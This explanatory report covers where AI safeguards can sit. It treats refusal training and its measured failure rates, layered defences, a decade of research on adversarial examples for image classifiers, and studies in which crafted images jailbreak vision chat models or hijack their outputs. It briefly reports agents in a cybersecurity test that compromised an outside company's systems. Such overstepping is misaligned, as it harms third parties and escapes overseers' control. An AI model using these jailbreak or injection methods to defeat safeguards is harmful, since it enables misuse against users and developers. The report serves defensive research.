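# Where to put AI safeguards if a model's refusals cannot be made robust

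## What refusal training does and where else a safeguard can sit

AI safeguards are technical and organisational measures that keep people from using an AI model for harm. The most familiar is refusal, where a chat model declines a request for help with, for example, a weapon or a break-in. Developers produce this behaviour through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests that the developer judges harmful. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, its users were finding jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give help it should have withheld. Developers have since added other safeguards around the model, from filters on its answers to checks on who may use it. How much they must rely on these depends on whether refusals can withstand a person who keeps searching for an input that defeats them.

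### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a network that predicts text. From a very large body of writing it learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At that stage it has no habit of refusing anything. The developer then trains it further on example conversations, and mixes in harmful requests that each come with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the objective of this stage. For a single example, with a prompt q and an answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, the quantity to be made small is

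$$\text{loss}(q, a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P_w(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here P is the probability that the network, with weights w, assigns to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the examples, both ordinary conversations and refusals, which makes the example answers more probable. The formula has no term for harm, so only the choice of examples reflects it, and the model has to generalise from them to requests outside the training data. This works well on typical requests. According to experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites, a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts.

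Reinforcement learning usually follows. People, or another model, grade the answers, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. For years, this training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5, its 2025 model. The newer method penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise rewards helpfulness, including the helpfulness of a refusal that offers a safe alternative. OpenAI found that the remaining mistakes were less severe, but mistakes still occur because this method also changes how likely each answer is rather than giving the model a fixed rule.

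Refusal is a learned tendency, so developers report it as a rate, which can change with the model's instructions and from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests on plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. On the company's consumer site, where the same model runs with a system prompt that includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The system prompt therefore cut failures from about one in 19 to about one in 200. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failures were refusals that drifted into practical detail. Fable 5 had scored 96.94% without a system prompt, so a newer model can refuse less reliably than its predecessor.

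This tendency is also stronger in some areas than in others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to extract harmful answers from a small open model before and after safety training. The training helped most against harassment and misinformation. For cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful output per unit of computation from the safety-trained version than from the original, probably because safety datasets cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others. In larger models, the gaps can depend on how a request is framed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that failures in several areas clustered in requests presented as fiction or as a mock-up.

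*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines how three open models of eight or nine billion weights compute a refusal. The mechanism depended on both the training method and the data. None of the three methods tested produced refusals that were at once spread over many components, harmless to general ability, and easy to correct with small edits. The result may not carry over in detail to the leading commercial models, which are far larger, but it gives a reason for caution, because a refusal that depends on a few components can be disrupted by changing only those few.

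### The average case and the worst case

A refusal rate over a list of test prompts describes average-case safety, meaning how the model treats the requests that people ordinarily send. Worst-case safety concerns the single best input an attacker can find. Let X be a set of inputs and G(x) the model's answer to input x. Refusal is robust on X if

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \text{HarmfulRequest}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{HarmfulAnswer}(G(x))$$

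or, in words, if no harmful request in X gets a harmful answer. One exception makes the statement false, however good the average. Researchers call an input that someone has built by deliberate search to produce such an exception an adversarial example. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used a test of the same form with a crude stand-in for harm, namely whether the output contained a word from a list of toxic ones. Models often answer with some randomness, and for that case they suggested counting an input as a success for the attacker once the probability of a toxic output exceeds a chosen threshold.

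A robustness claim depends on the choice of X, which could be all plain questions in English, all texts up to a certain length, or all images that look the same as a given photograph. Robustness on a narrow set does not imply robustness on a wider one. The word "harmful" is also less precise than the notation suggests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) points out that, because language is ambiguous, there is probably no exact test of whether an answer breaks a developer's guidelines.

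*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes two ways to bound the worst case. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, while a certificate, a mathematical proof covering every allowed input, shows that it is no worse than some limit. Scores for chat models generally come from attacks. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* acknowledges that most research, including its own, looks for jailbreaks an attacker could find in reasonable time and does not try to prove that none exist. A high score therefore means that the model withstood the attacks in the test.

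Repeated attempts also help the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that defences against prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeded on 99.79% of queries. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time in 15 attempts and about 88% of the time in 1,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures. On a separate set of attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the previous model. In some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

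### Tokens, pixels and vectors

The changes an attacker can try depend on the type of input. Software splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The attacker can replace one token with another but cannot change a token slightly, because every token must be an entry in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues call this a fundamental difficulty for attacks on text, since standard optimisation methods work by making small changes.

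An image, unlike a sequence of text tokens, can be changed by very small amounts. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is called high-dimensional because it consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each number usually has 256 possible values, which is fine enough that researchers treat the input as continuous. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues describe, a vision encoder first condenses the pixels into a vector that represents the picture. Another trained component, the projection model, converts this into vectors of the kind that represent tokens, and the language model reads them alongside the text. Commercial developers have not always published their designs, so theirs may differ.

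An attacker who has the model's weights can trace its calculations backwards from the answer to the pixels. In this white-box attack, the attacker works out which direction to change each pixel value to make a chosen answer more likely, then changes them all slightly at once. Many changes too small to see can add up to a large effect on the output. A black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and read outputs, has to find useful changes by trial and error. Sound is open to the same kind of search, because a recording is also a long series of finely adjustable numbers.

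### Who or what causes the harm

Carlini and colleagues distinguish the malicious user, who wants an answer the developer forbids, from the malicious third party, who plants instructions in something that an honest user's assistant will read. For example, an email might contain text telling the assistant to forward the user's other mail. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so refusals based only on the user's request would not stop this attack. The third party controls only part of the input and may have to keep the planted text inconspicuous, which can make the attack harder.

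A model can also act badly with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a separate route to harm and refers to an incident in which agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) were taking a cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of a company that was not part of it. Such misbehaviour calls for work on the model's own aims and monitoring of its conduct. The nine cases that follow concern malicious users and planted instructions.

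### From a request to harm in the world

Suppose a person with some training in biology asks a model how to produce a dangerous virus. Someone could stop the request at several points.

A request first arrives as input, perhaps with a picture attached, and a safety classifier can read it before the main model does. The classifier flags harmful exchanges, and is either a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. In a 2026 post on the biology safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic describes classifiers that look for forbidden requests and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, a model with less biological ability takes over the request.

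If the request gets through, the next safeguards are in the model itself. One is refusal training. Another is capability removal, in which the developer withholds the relevant training data or erases what the model learned from it, so the model is unable to help. A jailbreak can overcome a refusal more easily than it can supply knowledge the model lacks.

A model produces its answer one token at a time, so a classifier can read the answer as it appears and cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for both the user's input and the model's output. They increased computing by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

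A safeguard can also act on the account, using evidence from more than a single message. A developer can review conversations afterwards, link suspicious ones and close the account. OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Trusted access instead gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone may use Fable, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

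When a model works as an agent, its permissions limit what a bad answer can do. It might be able to read files, run programs or order supplies. OpenAI runs its coding agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and has a second model review certain commands that would reach beyond it. Under a written policy, the agent must also stop and ask the user in certain situations. In tests of office work, that policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. But the policy works only if the model follows it, so it resembles refusal training more than it resembles the sandbox, which holds even if an attacker has deceived the model. Limits like the sandbox are a form of containment, which reduces the damage after misuse or deception has succeeded.

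Finally, safeguards can sit outside the AI system. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs equipment, skill and materials, some of which come from suppliers who can check an order. In cybersecurity, the counterpart is to repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, and OpenAI counts help for defenders among the central parts of its approach. These measures work no matter which model gave the advice, or whether a model gave it at all.

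Input and output classifiers, account rules and, in many products, agent permissions sit in systems around the model, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. This is why Anthropic lists security against theft among its protections for Opus 5. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them without these safeguards and retrain them from release. In both cases, the only remaining safeguards are those inside the weights and those in the outside world.

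Developers of closed models combine several layers of safeguards, which is called defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each hole in one slice is covered by the next. Extra layers help only to the extent that their holes are in different places. Two classifiers trained on the same data may miss the same request, whereas a classifier and a DNA supplier fail for different reasons.

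Four questions help in judging a safeguard at any of these points:

- What must it recognise?
- What can the attacker vary?
- What does it cost lawful users?
- What happens after it fails?

A model trained to refuse has to recognise harm, often from a request whose purpose is unclear. An attacker can vary the wording, the story around it, the course of the conversation and, if the model accepts images, every pixel of an image. Lawful users are now rarely refused by mistake. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 wrongly refused none of the harmless requests without its standing instructions and 0.34% with them, so the instructions that made the model safer also made it slightly more prone to refuse. Once the model fails to refuse a harmful request, the user has the answer, and only a safeguard that acts after that point can still prevent the harm.

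## Image classifiers since 2013: defending a continuous input

Researchers had spent about ten years trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples before chat models began to accept pictures. A classifier is easier to study than a chat model because it gives each picture one label from a fixed list, so errors are easy to recognise and count. Most of the work uses the same few datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

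### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture x a chosen wrong label l. With every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they wanted the change r that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here f is the classifier, n is the number of pixel values, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and produced a wrong label. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

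Random noise did far less harm. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable still left a network right about half the time, while chosen changes roughly one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. The altered images also fooled networks they had not been built for, a property called transfer. Images made against one small network fooled a second on 20.3% of digits, although somewhat stronger random noise caused the second network no errors. Transfer helps a black-box attacker, who can build an adversarial example on their own model and then try it on the target.

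Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. They attacked software that detects malicious PDF files. The simulated attacker started with a malicious file and changed it step by step to lower the detector's suspicion score, staying within a set distance of the original. An attacker without access to the detector trained a substitute on similar data and attacked that. The detectors were easy to evade. The attacker's limits differed from those on an image because the attacker could add material to a PDF but could not feasibly remove it.

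### How small changes add up

At first, many researchers blamed the complicated, highly curved functions that deep networks compute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, which already appears in a model that only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a change η to the input x, the score becomes

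$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no value may change by more than ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. Every change then increases the score. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by εmn.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value moves by 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels out of 255) in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.04. The chosen change is therefore about 388 times as effective as the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it is only 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 values.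 Whether a shift of 15 changes the label depends on how far the image's score was from the boundary between classes.

Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear components because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, using an attack that treats the network as linear around the input and changes the input in a single step. The attack made one type of MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the network on such examples cut the error to 17.9%, whereas training it on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%. Noise was expected to help little, because it hardly ever points in the harmful direction.

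The linear account explains why adversarial examples take little computation to find, but it does not imply that they are inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear one, can represent a function that resists small changes, though ordinary training does not reward it for doing so. Their remedy, training on adversarial examples made in one step, was incomplete, because later attacks that took several small steps defeated networks trained only in this way.

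### Defences and adaptive attacks

Many early defences did well against existing attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. One method trained the classifier to put altered images in an extra class. It caught 98.5% of MNIST attacks when the attacker did not know about the detector. An attack designed to fool the classifier while avoiding the extra class succeeded every time, and it needed changes only about 10% larger.

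None of the ten withstood this treatment. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Even when the attacker was unaware of the detector, the extra-class approach detected 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary pictures.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified a common reason for such failures. A white-box attacker usually follows the gradient, which measures how the output changes with each pixel value. Some defences disrupted the gradient with abrupt processing steps, some made it random, and others passed the image through so many stages that the gradient became useless. The classifier still made errors on images close to ordinary ones, but the standard attack could no longer find them.

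Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on this effect. New attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Without the adversarial training that a few of them also used, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, such as when an attack with full access to the model does worse than one without it, or when allowing a larger change to the input doesn't make the attack more successful. Either sign means that the attack is probably weak and the defence may be no improvement.

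### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The other two defences of the nine trained the classifier on adversarial examples, which remains the most widely studied approach. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

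The inner part of the expression describes the attacker, who takes a picture x with correct label y and looks for the change δ, within an allowed set S, that maximizes the classifier's loss L. The outer part describes the developer, who adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of this worst loss. In most of these experiments, S contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training is the special case where S allows no change.

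The inner problem has no efficient exact solution for a large network, so the developer attacks each training picture with a series of small steps and trains on the result. If the attack often missed much worse changes, the trained network would be less safe than it seemed. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it reached very similar losses. This suggests that gradient attacks would rarely find anything much worse, though an isolated worse case remains possible.

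The networks reached 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks tested. They had to be considerably larger than networks that classify only ordinary images, because the boundary between classes becomes more complicated when it has to keep a distance from every image. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence, its accuracy was 47%, consistent with the original figure. They added that training against attacks under one kind of limit gives only partial protection against attacks under another.

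### Theorems about high dimensions

As defences kept failing, several groups asked whether robust classification was possible at all. Their proofs rest on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size. When n is large, nearly every point is therefore very close to any given equator, so a half-sphere and a thin band around it cover almost the whole sphere. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, the half-sphere grows the least when such a band is added. Any set covering at least half the sphere, together with a band of the same width, therefore also covers almost all of it.

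Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the artificial task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. A network they trained in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

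They then proved that, for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function. With 99% accuracy, the expression gives about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and about 0.006 in 150,528. The design of the network does not matter. The only way to push errors further from typical points is to make fewer of them.

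*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space with the concentration property. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs in such a space, a small expansion of this error region covers half the space, and a second small expansion covers nearly all of it. Almost every input is therefore a short distance from an error. If an input consists of n independent parts, the number of parts an attacker needs to alter grows only with √n.

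Both results assume that the classifier makes some errors to begin with. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced this with an assumption about how widely each class is spread. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. Everything outside its region then covers at least half, and expanding that outside part by a distance ε leaves very little untouched. Only the untouched points are safe, meaning correctly classified and more than ε from the boundary. If the class is nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform spread, the chance that a random member is safe is at most

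$$V \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}} \; \exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right)$$

For n = 150,528, ε = 0.01 and V = 1, this is about 0.03%, so more than 99.9% of the class is either already misclassified or can be made so by a move of one-hundredth of the sphere's radius.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for a cube, which suits images better than a sphere because each value runs from 0 to 1. If U is the highest density of the class, the chance that a random member is safe from changes of Euclidean length ε is at most U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). With U = 1 and ε = 1, this bound is again about 0.03%, even though a change of length 1 is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 for an image with 150,528 values. The theorem is much weaker when the attacker is limited in how much each value can change, as in most benchmarks.

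### Do natural images meet the assumptions?

The cube theorem's guarantee depends on U, which equals 1 only if the images of a class fill the cube evenly, in which case they look like random static. If a class instead evenly fills a smaller cube, half as wide in every direction, U is 2 to the power of 150,528. The theorem then guarantees nothing until the change reaches a length of about 129, equivalent to changing every value by a third of the full brightness range. Real photographs are far more concentrated than static, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

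Evidence suggests that training explains part of the weakness. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region containing 1% of MNIST digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. An ordinary network they trained had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the data would have allowed errors about five times as far away. A robust solution exists even for the artificial spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that found it with unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a near-perfect classifier for the same task from a modest amount of data.

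The number of dimensions also matters less than the theorems might suggest. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged, except that all distances double when the image's width doubles. They then compared 56-by-56-pixel digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed much of the difference to the CIFAR-10 pictures being more varied, which spreads each class more widely and so lowers U. Photographs may therefore fit the theorem's assumptions better than digits do, but nobody knows their exact distribution.

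Human vision is the standard counterexample to a general impossibility claim. People sometimes misidentify pictures, so if natural images were concentrated in the way Mahloujifar and colleagues assume, an invisible change could make a person misread almost any picture. This does not seem to happen in ordinary viewing. However, the comparison favours people, because what they see usually also defines the correct label and attackers cannot compute gradients through a human brain. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also cites evidence that images built to fool networks can fool people who see them only briefly.

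Human vision therefore makes it plausible that a robust classifier for natural images can exist, but does not show how to build one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the theorems as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Later work has looked at the networks instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to networks with random weights, which may behave differently from trained ones.

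### Randomized smoothing

A defender can avoid the contest between attacks and defences by proving that no small change to a given image will alter its label. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. It makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

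Let pA be the probability of the most frequent label and pB that of the runner-up. The label is then certain to stay the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The proof relies on the fact that moving the image a small distance shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by the same small distance. When the old and new distributions overlap heavily, the share of copies with each label cannot change much. A move of length d lowers the leading label's probability, at worst, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). The proof does not depend on any property of the network, so it holds for networks of any size.

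With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16. A change of that length spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each by 0.003, which is less than one grey level (1/255). The certificate holds however the attacker distributes a change shorter than R, so it covers turning a single value from 0 to 1, a change of length 1, but not moving every value by one grey level, which has a length of about 1.5.

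Larger certificates need more noise, which obscures more of the picture. At a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full brightness range, the network must still recognise the object 99% of the time to certify this radius. The system also has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, which makes each answer slower and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Finally, a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

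### Scores in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. For each category, the table lists the most robust model, its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), and the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

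| Images | Largest change allowed | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of the same model | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen from 46% in 2017 to about 75%, but the newest model in this comparison dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, but that model scored 74%, so the best accuracy is similar whichever is ranked first. These scores are upper limits, like any that come from attacks, and RobustBench invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks that lower them.

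The robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Some of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary classifiers use different designs. But when Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Someone who deploys such a model therefore accepts more everyday mistakes in return for resistance to attacks that may be rare.

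More computing power would help only slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss under attack, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. In the fitted version, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

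Their best model reached 74% with about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because it extends the fitted curve to about a billion times the computation of the largest training run. It also assumes the training methods of 2024, and better methods could change it. The more dependable conclusion is that gaining a few points by scaling those methods alone took a very large amount of computation.

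One explanation for the plateau is that the attack changes roughly a tenth of the tiny pictures so much that their original labels no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy on the benchmark would be about 90%. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target, and the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is closer to 15 points than to 25.

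### Attackers who need not keep the change small

An accuracy of 75% under attack is an average over the pictures in the test set. An attacker who can try several pictures does better, as with repeated attempts on a chat model. If the attacker tries ten random CIFAR-10 pictures, the chance that the best model fails on at least one is about 94%.

All these scores also depend on how much an attack may change the image. There has to be some limit, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "dog" is then the right answer. Athalye and colleagues used this fact to test attacks. With no limit on the change, any classifier should have 0% robustness, so an attack that does not always succeed must be faulty.

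The limit makes sense for a third party who has to hide a planted instruction from an honest user, but much less for a malicious user of a chat model, who has no reason to make the picture look like anything. A large change to the picture also doesn't alter the correct response, since no picture should cause the model to help with a harmful request. The model therefore has to withstand every possible image, whereas even the best scores and certificates for classifiers cover only a small region around each ordinary image.

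## Adversarial images against chat models trained to refuse

In 2023, researchers released open chat models that could read pictures. This exposed refusal training to adversarial images, which image classifiers had failed to handle for a decade. Carlini and colleagues attacked four of these models, along with three that read only text, to test whether refusals hold when an attacker searches for inputs that defeat them. The image attacks succeeded on all four. The text attacks mostly failed on the one text model with safety training, but a further experiment showed that this failure was poor evidence that the model was safe.

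### Text attacks that failed

Of the text models, GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, LLaMA was also trained to chat, and Vicuna, built on LLaMA, was trained to avoid toxic answers as well. For each test, Carlini and colleagues picked a toxic phrase of one to three tokens and used their full access to the weights to search for up to 30 tokens of user text that would make the model write it. As in a real chat product, they could not alter the marker between the user's message and the answer, so they never controlled the last tokens of the model's input.

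Two leading search methods of the time, ARCA and GBDA, succeeded in 0% to 8% of cases on Vicuna, depending on the method and on whether the added tokens came before or after the user's question. With the tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA.

The failed attacks on Vicuna could mean that its safety training worked, or that the search methods were too weak to find inputs that did exist. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They ran huge numbers of token sequences through GPT-2 and kept cases in which a few sequences, about one in a million, made it produce an unusual word. Then they had each search method look for such a sequence. Because brute force had already found one in every case, any failure was due to the search method.

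ARCA solved 11.1% of the test cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. A method that finds a working input 11% of the time when one exists will fail 89% of the time on a vulnerable model and 100% of the time on a safe one, so a single failure hardly helps to tell the two apart. The test cases used GPT-2 and harmless target words because brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute. But GPT-2 was the easiest of the three models to attack, so the methods were unlikely to do better on Vicuna.

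### Images that succeeded

Carlini and colleagues used the standard white-box attack for image classifiers on the chat models that accept images. They adjusted each image to produce only the opening words of a harmful answer, because a model that had begun such an answer tended to continue it. The attack succeeded every time within 500 steps on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4.

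The changes to the starting image were small. LLaVA was the easiest model to attack, with an average change of Euclidean length 0.86, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the other three. All four models connect a vision encoder to a language model in broadly similar ways, so details of the design can make an attack easier or harder without preventing it.

The score of 100% measures only whether the toxic phrase appeared, not whether the model gave useful help with a crime. In a separate example, a model refused to explain how to get away with murder but began to answer when the request included an attack image. Its advice was poor, probably because the model was not very capable.

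The language model receives a picture as vectors like those for words, so the attack's success shows that some vectors make it give harmful answers despite its training to refuse. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find ordinary text with the same effect.

### One image for many requests

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) had described a similar attack shortly before in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They attributed the vulnerability to images being continuous and high-dimensional. They adjusted one picture to make the model more likely to write 66 hateful sentences, then showed it that picture with each of 40 harmful requests, without tailoring the picture to any of them. They collected ten answers to each request and judged them by hand. The table gives the share of harmful answers from MiniGPT-4, a model built on Vicuna.

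| Requests | Ordinary picture | Attack picture, with no limit on the change | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences insulted one gender, one race and humanity as a whole, but the picture also made the model more willing to write misleading medical advice and guides to arson. The picture was close to a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

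MiniGPT-4 was weakly defended even before the attack, since it gave harmful answers to half the requests about violence when shown an ordinary picture. But the attack also worked on a model with stronger safety training, a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which Qi and colleagues considered the best-aligned open model of the time. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an attack picture raised the model's share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 52.3%.

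The text attack used 32 tokens, as many as MiniGPT-4 uses for a picture, and took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack. It still did worse in every category, and on violence it did worse than no attack at all. Qi and colleagues also compared the number of possible inputs, taking a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a text of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000:

$$256^{3 \times 224 \times 224} \approx 10^{362{,}507} \qquad \text{against} \qquad (10^4)^{32} = 10^{128}$$

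For images, an attacker can use the gradient to find the useful ones among the many possibilities. Without that information, the extra possibilities would not help, because nobody could try even 10¹²⁸ texts. These counts alone therefore do not explain why images are easier to attack.

### Control over the exact answer

An attacker who plants an image for someone else's assistant to read may need to do more than get past its refusals. They might want the assistant to send the user a particular link or pass on private data. Bailey, Ong and colleagues tested such attacks on LLaVA with Llama 2 Chat in *Image Hijacks* (2024). They compared images with GCG, a text attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, and gave GCG 32 tokens, the number LLaVA uses for one image. The attack images in the table change no pixel value by more than 16/255.

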